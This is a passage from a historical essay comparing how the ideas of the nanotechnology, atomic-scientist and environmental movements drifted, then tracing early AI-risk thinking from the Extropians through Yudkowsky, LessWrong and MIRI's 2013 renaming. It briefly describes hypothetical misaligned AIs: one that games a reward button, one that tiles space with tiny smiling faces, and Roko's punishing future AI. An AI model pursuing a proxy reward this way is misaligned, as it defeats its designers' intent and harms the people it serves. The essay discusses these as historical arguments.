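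The initiative defined its subject mainly by size, as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometres, where materials can have unusual properties. This definition covered a lot of chemistry, materials science and electronics, including the 90-nanometre-wide wires that ordinary chip factories were making by 2006. A laboratory could therefore count its work as nanotechnology without any interest in assemblers. Drexler complained in *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* that the word was now "little more than a marketing term" for work that scientists had been doing for decades. Mark Ratner, who had written an introduction to nanotechnology, agreed that researchers were using the name to make small-scale chemistry and biology sound more impressive.

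Some scientists had not wanted to use the word "nanotechnology". Stan Williams, who ran a laboratory at Hewlett-Packard, told Toumey that he had named his group "Quantum Science Research" to avoid the word's associations, and that he and his colleagues adopted it only because the public already used it so widely. Organizations had reasons both to use the word and to avoid it, because it attracted money but also had a reputation that scientists had to spend time overcoming.

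Drexler responded by renaming his own programme "molecular manufacturing", which left "nanotechnology" to the people who had taken over the word. In the terms used for AI, the meaning of "nanotechnology" drifted, and Drexler kept his original idea under a new name.

### The dispute over feasibility

If assemblers could not work, the government corrected the definition by leaving them out. Smalley became the best-known advocate of the view that they could not work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of four letters between the two men, which the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed on 1 December 2003.

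Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms near a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. He said assemblers would bring molecules together without them, as enzymes do, and as ribosomes do when they build proteins in living cells.

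Smalley then asked where a machine would get its enzymes and how it would replace damaged ones. All known enzymes of this kind work in water, he said, so a machine that relied on them could not make steel, silicon or most of the other materials of modern technology. He added that chemists had looked for centuries for a chemistry that was as selective as an enzyme's but worked without water, and that if Drexler had one in mind, he should explain it.

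Drexler answered that his design contained no enzymes or cells. In a desktop "nanofactory", conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in the right orientation and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules away. He claimed that suitable reactions could run at a million or more steps a second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Small parts would also make the factory productive, since a part a million times smaller can move a million times as often. Smalley, unconvinced, wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually produce some reaction but rarely the desired one, because the atoms must follow a particular path through many dimensions at once. He expected that a mechanical arm could reliably perform very few reactions.

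Smalley made the stronger argument about chemistry, because he wanted a list of working reactions and Drexler offered principles and a book of calculations instead. But Smalley overreached when he treated the missing strategy as an admission that the idea could not work, since a machine that nobody has demonstrated may still be possible. He ended by accusing Drexler and the people around him of having "scared our children", which was an objection to the idea's effects and had no bearing on its truth.

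The physicist Richard Jones raised a different technical doubt in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He pointed out that Drexler had taken living cells as proof that molecular machines were possible and then drawn machines with cogs and gears. Biological machines work on quite different principles from large ones because physics in water at that scale is so different, so ribosomes are weaker evidence for tiny factories than they seem. Jones also rejected the story that chemists had hijacked money meant for Drexler. He estimated that a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology research took place in the United States, and said that researchers in Asia and Europe had carried on without noticing the quarrel.

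A version of the bill that became the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically possible. At a late stage, legislators replaced this with a study of "molecular self-assembly", which chemists could already achieve. In self-assembly, molecules form a pattern on their own, as water molecules do when water freezes. The New Atlantis, which sympathized with Drexler, reported in 2004 that an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had admitted to a reporter that the Alliance had asked Senator John McCain's staff to have the original study removed.

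The Act became law two days after the Drexler-Smalley exchange appeared, and authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years. Congress had cut the study of Drexler's machines but still addressed the dangers he had warned about. The Act called for a review of whether self-replicating machines needed standards or safeguards, and required officials to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity". Some legislators evidently still believed they were funding a revolution. In the House debate, Michael Burgess of Texas spoke of moving to "an age of self-replication".

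The committee that carried out the feasibility study chose to look beyond self-assembly after all. In the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) it explained that simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts. If each of N steps fails independently with probability p, a flawless product appears with probability

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

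With one error per million steps, a product that takes a million steps is flawless about 37 percent of the time, and one that takes ten million steps is flawless about once in 22,000 attempts. Drexler's factories would need some form of error correction, as well as very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee acknowledged that he had given technical arguments for all of these, but it thought the reliability of such systems very hard to predict. It recommended experiments, according to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

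Drexler told the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (2014) that there had been pressure to prevent the study and then to make its conclusion negative. This is one side's account, and the committee did not reach a negative conclusion. But about three years after the study, Keiper wrote that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the experiments.

The timing counts against the view that scientists were simply correcting Drexler's mistakes. Doubts about him were older than the funding, since Whole Earth Review (1990) was already writing of a "cult of Nanotechnology". But the government defined the field about six years before the first official assessment, and an industry group tried to stop that assessment, which it had little reason to fear if it was sure that Drexler's ideas were impossible. Perhaps most scientists sincerely thought the programme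 hopeless, and those who depended on public money also had an interest in not finding out whether it was.

Later events have not resolved the question. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when it might arrive. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, still placed it at an early stage and complained that old, speculative papers dominated the literature. This could be because the idea is wrong or because hardly anyone has paid to test it.

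### Drexler's fate, and the predictions

A venture capitalist and a Nobel laureate were in the Oval Office when President George W. Bush signed the Act, but Drexler was not. In *The Once & Future Nano King*, McCray describes how mainstream scientists had gradually pushed Drexler to the margins, and how he reappeared at Oxford in 2011 in a programme on future technology that Nick Bostrom directed. In a 2013 book, Drexler replaced the term "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing". People concerned with AI were the most patient audience for his original question. Open Philanthropy, which investigated it, became a major funder of AI safety. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, which published *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, lists the subject as sometimes worth working on, but below its top priorities.

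Research on the risks of nanotechnology moved away from him too. Andrew Maynard, who co-chaired a US government group on its health and environmental effects, recalled with a colleague in The Conversation (2023) that officials and scientists concentrated on tangible matters such as human and environmental safety, regulation and public consultation. They consider this approach a success and recommend it to people working on AI. It probably did make existing products safer, but it also meant that a "risk of nanotechnology" was now usually a risk from small particles. A similar shift occurred when governments renamed their AI safety institutes.

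The case fits prediction 6 well on the surface. An established field took up nanotechnology once it had money, respected advocates and a version phrased in terms of problems that chemists and physicists already recognized. But the field mostly adopted the name rather than Drexler's ideas, so counting institutes with "nano" in their titles would overstate his movement's success.

Smalley unintentionally supplied some evidence for prediction 7, that conclusions outlast the reasoning behind them. Before he spoke to about 700 Houston school students in 2003, he read the 30 best essays they had written on nanotechnology. Nearly half of these students assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those who did were deeply worried about them. By then Drexler had been describing factories without roaming replicators for eleven years. Thirty selected essays are not a representative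 sample, but the students had nothing to gain from the older version, so the newer one seems to have been lost in retelling.

Prediction 1 fits this case less well. Foresight and Drexler had little prospect of reaching their goal, yet they kept it when a milder one would have brought allies and perhaps grants. They did soften their account of the danger. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, proponents by 2004 were stressing the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic replicators. The safer design was convenient for an organization with a frightening reputation, but Drexler had published it in 1992, eight years before Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Foresight was also never as secure as the institutions the prediction describes. The predictions about schism hardly apply, because Drexler did not leave an organization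 but was excluded from the field that formed around his term.

### The atomic scientists

The scientists who built the atomic bomb began their campaign before anyone had used it. In June 1945 a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that the United States could not keep a monopoly because the basic science was known everywhere. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it harder to win other countries' trust, and that without trust there would be an arms race. It wanted the bomb demonstrated in an uninhabited place instead. After Hiroshima, scientists at several laboratories formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, and a group in Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

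Their main demand was international control of atomic energy. The most developed version was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, to which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer contributed much of the thinking. It argued that because the same mines and plants can serve power stations or bombs, inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions, which the government could hide. But if an international authority ran all the dangerous activities itself, any country that tried to mine uranium on its own would reveal its intentions by doing so. And if a country seized the authority's plants, the others would have warning.

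Scientists successfully lobbied against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy, and in August 1946 President Truman signed a law that created a civilian commission. But the campaign failed abroad. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union wanted existing bombs destroyed first and would not accept the inspections. By the end of 1946 the negotiations were deadlocked, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

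From then on, scientists influenced policy chiefly as advisers. In October 1949 a committee under Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered work on it three months later. In 1957 President Eisenhower brought a science advisory committee into the White House. The following year Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva to work out whether instruments could detect secret nuclear tests, which helped prepare the 1963 treaty banning all but underground tests. The new goal was called arms control. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined it as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for, a definition that allowed both sides to keep their bombs.

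A change in the facts explains this shift better than the drift toward caution that Weber and Michels would lead one to expect. The goal had stalled and the demand became milder, as in prediction 1, but the organizations did not act to preserve themselves. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Albert Einstein chaired, wound down within a few years and did not look for another purpose. International ownership of uranium made most sense while one country had the bomb and might trade it away. Once there were two hostile nuclear powers, a verifiable limit on tests was worth having, and even people who still wanted the original plan could work for it. The physicist Hans Bethe belonged to Einstein's committee in the 1940s and led a White House panel on a test ban in 1958.

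The government also chose whom it listened to. In 1954 it took away Oppenheimer's security clearance, in part because he had opposed the hydrogen bomb, while Edward Teller, who had championed it, kept his influence. Other advisers could see that dissent might end their own access. A movement's message can change without anyone in it changing their mind, because officials consult some of its members and not others. Leo Szilard, who had helped start the effort, returned to politics and in 1962 founded a council that raised money for sympathetic Senate candidates.

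The campaign's effect on the public gives stronger support to prediction 7. Scientists had described what an atomic bomb would do to an American city so that people would see the need for international control. In *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), the historian Paul Boyer argued that the fear outlasted the proposal for international control and made the public more willing to support American nuclear superiority. The Soviet bomb could have had the same effect without the campaign, since it gave Americans an obvious reason to want a larger arsenal. Still, people dropped the step in the argument that needed explaining, from "this weapon could destroy us" to "so no nation should own it".

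### Environmentalism

Environmentalism is a better test of the predictions about schism than the other two movements because it had large membership organizations. The Sierra Club, founded in California in 1892, began as a society of mountaineers who wanted to protect wild places. David Brower became its first executive director in 1952 and turned it into a national campaigning organization. In 1966 he ran newspaper advertisements against dams in the Grand Canyon. The tax authorities responded by ending the club's right to receive tax-deductible gifts, but many new members joined. The bolder message thus replaced some of the club's income from gifts with income from new members, as Zald and Ash would have expected where potential supporters were growing impatient.

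The club split over a nuclear power plant. In 1966 its board accepted a plant at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, to save sand dunes elsewhere. Brower opposed the deal in public. He also spent money freely and acted without the board's approval, and his opponents made the 1969 board election a contest over who ran the club. His side lost, and he resigned in May. Within months he founded Friends of the Earth, which included opposition to nuclear power among its causes.

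This fits prediction 3 fairly well, since the disagreement about the plant was three years old when the board moved to control its director. It fits prediction 5 only for a time. The breakaway group was more radical, but in 1974 the Sierra Club also came out against new nuclear reactors, so the core did not simply grow more conservative. New concerns about reactor safety may have persuaded the club's directors, or they may have noticed what younger environmentalists wanted.

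The pattern repeated at Friends of the Earth, which Brower had founded. In the 1980s the group was in debt, and its board wanted to move the headquarters from San Francisco to Washington to be nearer to Congress. Brower fought the plan, lost, and left in 1986. He had already set up another organization, the Earth Island Institute.

Earth First! is the textbook case of a radical splinter group. The Wilderness Society, a respectable conservation group, hired a new director in 1978 who brought in lawyers, economists and professional managers, and many of its field staff left. Around the same time, the US Forest Service reviewed 62 million acres of roadless land and recommended protecting about 15 million. Dave Foreman, a lobbyist for the society, concluded that moderation had achieved little. In 1980, about two years after the society's routinization began, he and a few friends started Earth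 First!. Its motto was "No compromise in defense of Mother Earth", and some of its supporters sabotaged logging equipment. Foreman also hoped that an extreme group would make the Sierra Club look reasonable, so the split was partly a division of labour.

Earth First! had no formal membership, but it asked for heavy commitment, including the risk of prison. By 1990 it had divided over whether to focus on wilderness or join wider campaigns for social justice, and Foreman left. In 1992, activists in Britain who wanted to go further in sabotage formed the Earth Liberation Front. This supports prediction 4, on groups that demand a great deal. The Sierra Club asked for little more than a subscription. When Friends of the Earth broke away from it in 1969, few ordinary members had to choose a side, because they could belong to both.

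Governments took up a different strand of the movement. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to argue that if population, industry and pollution kept growing as they had, the world would reach its limits within a century. Governments could not easily adopt that conclusion, and poorer countries objected strongly because they had not yet had the growth that rich countries now proposed to stop. In 1987 a United Nations commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland, the prime minister of Norway, offered an alternative. Its report, *Our Common Future*, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs without leaving future generations unable to meet theirs. The commission put the needs of the poor first and expected manufacturing to grow several times over to meet them. More than 170 governments endorsed a programme along these lines at Rio de Janeiro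 in 1992.

The economist Herman Daly objected that "sustainable growth" was a contradiction, because an economy cannot grow forever inside an ecosystem that does not grow. He accepted "sustainable development" if it meant improvement without greater use of materials. The phrase could mean either, so a finance ministry and a conservation group could both endorse it. This ambiguity makes it look like a message adapted to suit its audience, although Brundtland's commission was also answering a valid objection, that a theory of environmental limits was incomplete if it ignored poverty. The people who raised that objection had no interest in making the message comfortable for industry.

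### What the cases have in common, and what they can prove

In each case governments adopted the part of the message that their existing agencies could carry out. An agency can fund research on small particles, send experts to a conference on detecting nuclear tests, or attach environmental conditions to a loan, but none could hand the world's uranium to an international owner or end economic growth. The seven predictions mostly concern how advocates change their own ideas, and leave out this selection by governments. Drexler and Szilard kept saying roughly what they had said before, while officials took what they could use from the people around them.

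Prestige did not protect an idea from this treatment. The atomic scientists had great prestige, yet their central proposal fared no better than Drexler's. Splits were common among environmental groups because they had staff, budgets and boards to fight over. They were rare among scientists, who could disagree and stay in the same profession.

The cases also differ in how much anyone could know about the danger. After August 1945 nobody doubted that atomic bombs worked, so the argument was about politics. The argument about Drexler's assemblers never got past whether they were possible, and funders of nanotechnology could ignore them for decades because no one built anything like them. The AI case began the same way, with a machine that existed only in theory, but the technology then advanced quickly.

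Three cases cannot show how often ideas change in these ways, particularly when whoever picked them already knew that the ideas had changed. Other warnings fared better. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed on precautions for experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms. The US government issued rules based on them the next year, and relaxed the rules as experiments turned out to be safer than feared. Policy there changed in response to evidence, so including that case would make drift look less inevitable. Nanotechnology is also not fully independent evidence, because some of the people who later chose the words for AI had watched Drexler lose control of the word "nanotechnology". The environmental splits are the cleanest test of the three, because Zald and Ash published their propositions in 1966, before any of the splits had happened.

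## Mailing lists and the first institute, 1996 to 2012

The people who developed the AI risk argument at first wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Within about six years, the most active of them expected it to kill everyone unless someone first solved a hard technical problem. This was probably the largest change in ideas about AI risk, and AI companies, governments and large donors cannot have caused it, because they had not yet taken up the subject.

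### The Extropians and the wish for speed

In 1988 Max More and a fellow student at the University of Southern California started *Extropy*, a magazine for transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. An institute and a mailing list followed. *Cosmos-politanism*, a history of transhumanist politics by Bell and Taillandier, describes the Extropians as libertarians who saw little value in any institution except the market. Most of them wanted private contracts to replace the state altogether, and some planned free settlements in international waters or in space.

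Members of the list often discussed the Singularity, an idea they took from Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), which predicted that people would soon create entities more intelligent than themselves. Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen, was posting to the list by November 1996. His message *Sites* (1996) announced a web page that gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

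He was already thinking about how the idea would spread, and he deliberately chose the part of his beliefs most likely to survive retelling. In a passage that Finney (1996) quoted in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he proposed a pamphlet for newcomers and predicted that the Singularity would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was "smaller, slimmer, less vulnerable" and easier to remember.

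His hurry rested on an argument about morality, which he described years later in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008) and related posts. If some things are truly right, a superintelligence would find out what they are better than people can, and would do them. If nothing is right or wrong, no outcome is worse than any other, so that case can be ignored when deciding what to do. He concluded that building a superintelligence was the sensible course either way. He later saw that he had assumed, without justification, that whatever is right must be compelling to every possible mind. Without that assumption, some things could be right and a superintelligence might still not care about them.

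He had set up a second mailing list, SL4, short for "shock level four", for people who could discuss the strangest futures calmly. In an early message to the list, he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of survival. He feared a war fought with nanotechnology, which he expected before 2015, but he did not yet fear AI. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI. Building one sooner therefore looked like a safety measure, because a superintelligence might arrive in time to prevent the war.

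The Singularity Institute opened in July 2000. Natasha Vita-More, another Extropian, asked whether it would study the coming Singularity or "exercise a belief system". Yudkowsky (2000) replied in *Re: Simplify!*, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

Some people on the list were already uneasy. That October, one of them wrote in *Re: Eliezer S. Yudkowsky' whopper* that the approach of a Singularity "scares the hell out of me", and that they would probably lobby to prevent it if they saw a workable way. In *Re: Pointless*, Atkins (2000) defended the Institute against another alarmed member by saying that it had no plans to use evolutionary programming, in which software improves by variation and selection instead of design. So when Yudkowsky changed his mind, he moved toward a fear that others on the list had already voiced.

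### From speed to fear

The Institute's first long technical statement, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), already counted badly designed AI as an existential risk. But Yudkowsky expected the solution to take fairly little work. He thought even a hurried project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. He also thought that power corrupts people because of how they evolved, and that a designed mind need not share this weakness. He therefore saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed to superintelligence".

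He opposed regulation. He argued that the most advanced projects would tend to have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to get Friendliness right, whereas a committee would enforce whatever guidelines it found plausible. If governments outlawed AI research, he thought, the lead would probably pass to a fringe group or a rogue state.

The 2001 work is optimistic, even though one of its premises is that more computing power makes AI easier to build, because less brilliant researchers can succeed by brute force, but does not obviously make an AI easier to keep Friendly. Yudkowsky took this as a reason to build Friendly AI early, before too many other people could build the unfriendly kind.

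In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that he changed his mind late in 2002. He recalled looking back at his 1997 proposals and realizing what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. He reasoned that only a tiny fraction of the goals an AI could have are good for people, so a designer who does not know how to give it one of those will almost certainly fail. Other would-be builders told him he could not be certain their designs would fail. He thought this was like asking how anyone could be sure a ticket would not win the lottery.

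He also stopped measuring his project against its rivals. In 2001 he had been concerned with whether a careful team could keep up with a careless one, but he now reasoned that even the best team in the world could kill everyone. He concluded that the only safe policy was not to proceed "until I know positively that the ground is safe".

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) took the new view, describing the hard part of Friendly AI as designing a framework for its goals "that doesn't automatically wipe out the human species". An AI whose users pressed a reward button whenever it pleased them might fill the solar system with ever larger representations of its total reward, and one trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces.

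Bill Hibbard, who had proposed building machines that recognize human expressions, objected to the example of the smiling faces. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) quotes his reply that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do, so a molecular picture of a smile would not fool it. This reply doesn't address the machine's goal, which is the subject of the example. A machine could easily tell a picture from a person and still prefer the picture if the goal it had learned counted both.

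In 2004 Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence. He looked forward to a future in which "stars and galaxies become our cities", and he meant to help build the machine that would make it possible. But he had changed his mind about what would happen if people built that machine without knowing how to choose its goals.

### Why the view changed

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, explains the transhumanist turn to safety as a rebranding. In 2002 James Hughes, a leading transhumanist, advised the movement that it would win more support if it stressed safety and accepted a role for government. Gleiberman argues that transhumanists took this approach while keeping their original goals, and counts Yudkowsky's work as an example. Yudkowsky's reversal came in the same year as Hughes's advice, and he did keep his goal, both of which fit Gleiberman's argument.

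But the reversal was poor public relations. He wanted the respect of other AI builders, and he later wrote that saying "I'm not ready to write code" made a person's status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon". Gleiberman also quotes the Institute telling donors in 2002 that the Singularity was the most effective way to do good with a given amount of money. Admitting that nobody there knew how to bring it about safely was unlikely to strengthen that appeal. Warnings about AI eventually raised a great deal of money, but he could not have counted on that in 2002.

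The rebranding account fits Nick Bostrom's circle better. In 1998 he and other members of the Extropians list founded the World Transhumanist Association, and Bell and Taillandier quote its aim of bringing transhumanism "to academic respectability". A wish to reach academics therefore explains some of the change in tone. But Bostrom also made arguments that an Extropian would have seen as a change of substance. He thought that markets would not pay for humanity's long-term survival, that people could not learn to avoid extinction by trial and error, and that states would have to cooperate. He also thought that preventing extinction could even justify violating a country's sovereignty.

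Transhumanists also had no single creed to rebrand. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds that writings on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence contain partly conflicting ideas about what would drive history. These include the freedom of individuals to remake themselves, the market's power to organize knowledge, and a rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term. Bostrom's concern with existential risk belongs with the third idea, and the Extropians' politics mostly with the first two.

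The best explanation for Yudkowsky's change of view is that he learned something. He credited an "insight into optimization", which he reached by thinking, without an experiment or a new kind of AI to prompt it. His conclusion could be right, but nobody could test it on a machine, so his insight was a weaker reason to change a view than the evidence about gradual progress that later led many people to drop the idea of a sudden jump.

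We also have only his word for his reasons. He wrote the 2008 account six years afterwards, as a lesson for readers of a blog about clear thinking. The papers of 2001 and 2004 confirm that his view changed and roughly when, but suggest that it changed less abruptly than the story of a single moment in 2002 implies. In 2004 he wrote that he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen, and had not acknowledged that there was a problem until he was twenty, his age when the Institute opened.

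### What an AI should value, and how to make it hold

Yudkowsky separated the question of what a Friendly AI should value from how to make it hold those values, even while it rewrites its own program. He proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as an answer to the first question.

Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's decision is for A but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's terms, is for B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. The AI would estimate humanity's volition, meaning what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

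In measuring agreement, the AI would consider how strong and clear people's preferences were, not just how many people held them. A strong, clear preference of 10 percent of people might outweigh a minor, confused preference of 60 percent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky reasoned that people today might not understand the wishes of their distant future selves, so it was safer to let those selves veto a plan than impose one. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI was supposed to call a programmer or shut down.

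He preferred this to giving the AI a list of moral principles. Suppose that human values are a sum of many parts, and that a number U(x) scores how good an outcome x is:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

If programmers managed to copy the first ten parts of human values into an AI, it would ignore the other 235. If they left out liberty, for example, the AI might take away people's liberty to keep them from harm. Yudkowsky also thought that programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

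Coherent extrapolated volition met serious objections. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says that the idea would be difficult to program and that human values might not converge however much people learned. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the theory discounted politics before the singularity, when people would be deciding who built the AI and on what terms. Pueyo (2018) made a similar complaint in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, finding that writers on superintelligence still treated it as a technical problem and did not question the economic and political system.

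Yudkowsky did consider his proposal obsolete almost immediately, as the wiki also reports, but he kept its method for finding out what people want. He wrote in the paper that he had confused this method with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He meant the method only as a starting point, which could replace itself with whatever humanity turned out to prefer, including something that was not an AI.

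Yudkowsky wanted people to stop arguing about values for the time being. Until someone solved the technical problem, he wrote, a designer's intentions would be "irrelevant to the outcome", and debating them was like planning the victory party before the revolution. A later essay, *"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term*, calls the choice of values "goalcraft" and the technical problem "aimability", and claims that almost all technical work on alignment now concerns aimability. It says goalcraft has no common name because Yudkowsky, in the SL4 years, decided to discourage talk of life after the singularity. The essay quotes no message in which he did so, but the 2004 paper gives the claim some support.

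AI companies later used "alignment" to mean making a system do what its developer intends. This narrower meaning obviously suited them, but commercial interest doesn't fully explain it, because the founding community had already put that half of the problem first when it had nothing to sell.

### From SL4 to LessWrong

In November 2006 Yudkowsky began writing for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, alongside the economist Robin Hanson. He posted almost every day for long stretches, on probability, psychology, evolution and the philosophy of mind as well as AI. He had found that arguments about AI often got stuck on more basic mistakes, so he tried to address those first. In 2009 his posts, known as the Sequences, became the core reading for a new site, LessWrong.

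Anyone could join LessWrong in a few minutes, but regular members expected newcomers to know the Sequences, which ran to hundreds of posts, and often told people who repeated a familiar mistake to read them. Members could vote comments up or down, so newcomers soon learned which arguments and manners other members respected. Some people found the site through local meetups, and others through a serial novel that Yudkowsky began in 2010, in which Harry Potter has had a scientific education.

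The Sequences were a slow way to spread an idea, but they preserved much more of the reasoning than a pamphlet about the Singularity could have. Readers who finished them knew why a superintelligence might not share human values. However, only people willing to read for weeks received the argument in that form.

### Charisma and exclusiveness

Yudkowsky worried openly that the community might become a cult. Late in 2007 he published a series of posts on the subject, including *Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult*, which argued that any group with an unusual goal will drift toward becoming a cult unless it keeps resisting. Another post discussed the circle around the novelist Ayn Rand. He advised watching for specific errors, such as admiring an idea so much that criticism of it becomes unwelcome. However, members of a group can also take such advice as proof that they are safe.

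Some of Yudkowsky's authority was charismatic in Weber's sense. In *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he told the Extropians that he knew "in excruciating detail" how impossible it is to imagine a more intelligent mind, because he had personal experience of differences in intelligence. He admitted that he was "pulling rank", but he held no office on the list, so the rank could come only from his supposed gifts.

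In July 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post by a user called Roko and banned discussion of it. The post concerned a future AI that might punish people who had known about it and failed to help create it, and Yudkowsky thought the idea itself could harm readers. The members had no procedure for overruling him. Several protested on the site, and one of them observed that the objectors mostly came from outside the circle around Yudkowsky and the Institute. People in that circle may have objected less because they deferred to him, or because they understood his reasons better.

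There is a good deal of evidence that people did not simply defer to Yudkowsky. In September 2000 a member of the Extropians list dismissed his plans as hot air, and in *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin* Yudkowsky replied that he was "starting to get pretty sick of your attitude". A reader commenting on his 2008 confession called his approach "batty as hell". Later posts that link to *What I Think, If Not Why*, a summary of his conclusions, include one from 2010 on what its writer wanted the Institute to publish and one from 2011 asking for people's best arguments about risks from AI. Other members voted both posts up.

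The Institute had also acquired the usual positions of an organization. Yudkowsky signed his messages as a research fellow, while other people served as president or executive director. Potential supporters wanted to see results. In a conversation recorded by GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, whether the Institute had produced any useful papers or tools. Tallinn said that its most important contribution, "by far", was to have pointed out the problem. He admired Yudkowsky's insight, but that didn't commit him to doing what Yudkowsky said.

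LessWrong was an inclusive organization, since it required nothing of its readers and they could leave without telling anyone. The circle around the Institute was closer to an exclusive one. Most of its members had absorbed the Sequences, and some moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, shared houses or gave away a large part of their income. Under Prediction 4, we would expect splits in that circle. Few if any had happened by 2012, perhaps because there was still so little money or power to fight over. When LessWrong started, Hanson kept Overcoming Bias, and people went on reading both.

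The clearest division of the period came earlier, between the Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association, and it fits prediction 5 badly. Zald and Ash expected a breakaway group to be more radical, but the World Transhumanist Association was milder than the Extropy Institute. The division may not count as a true schism, since people could belong to both groups. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse", but the splits it describes are mostly between doctrines.

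### What they still disagreed about in 2012

The longest dispute was about how quickly an AI would become more intelligent. In 2000 Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher building a system called Webmind, imagined a Friendly AI that would grow more intelligent slowly while it worked in a human economy. In *Re: "friendly AI" research*, Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that the change would be very rapid, or at least that it made sense to design for a rapid change.

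Hanson was harder to persuade. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their arguments, mainly from Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve its own software so fast that it would soon outstrip the rest of the world. Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth and thought many groups would trade and copy one another's improvements, so the whole economy would speed up together. If Hanson was right, the goals of any one machine mattered less, and laws and property mattered more. The Institute published the book, although half of it argued against the Institute's main premise.

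Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, disagreed about what to do first. In a comment on the 2008 confession, he argued that people who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also thought the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that waited for it was unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that there was no point in building powerful AI faster without knowing that the outcome would be good. Both accepted that an unfriendly AI would be dangerous, but they disagreed about whether to start building.

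In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long criticism of the Institute on LessWrong. He said that an advanced AI could work as a tool that calculates and displays answers but leaves people to act on them, and that the Institute had neglected this possibility. He also doubted that the Institute was the right organization for its mission. LessWrong's members voted it one of the most highly rated posts in the site's history.

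LessWrong's readers disagreed about whether AI was the chief danger. In the site's 2011 and 2012 surveys, more of them chose an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI as the most likely way for most of humanity to die before 2100.

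## Entry into universities, philanthropy and machine learning, 2013 to 2019

In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had recently sold its annual conference to Singularity University, a training company in California, and people kept confusing the two organizations. Dropping the word "Singularity" probably also helped with academics. Over the next six years the founding community's ideas reached professors, large donors and researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data or experience. The terms "AI safety" and "alignment" replaced "Friendly AI", though people still disagree about what the new terms first meant.

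### A book, a conference and new money

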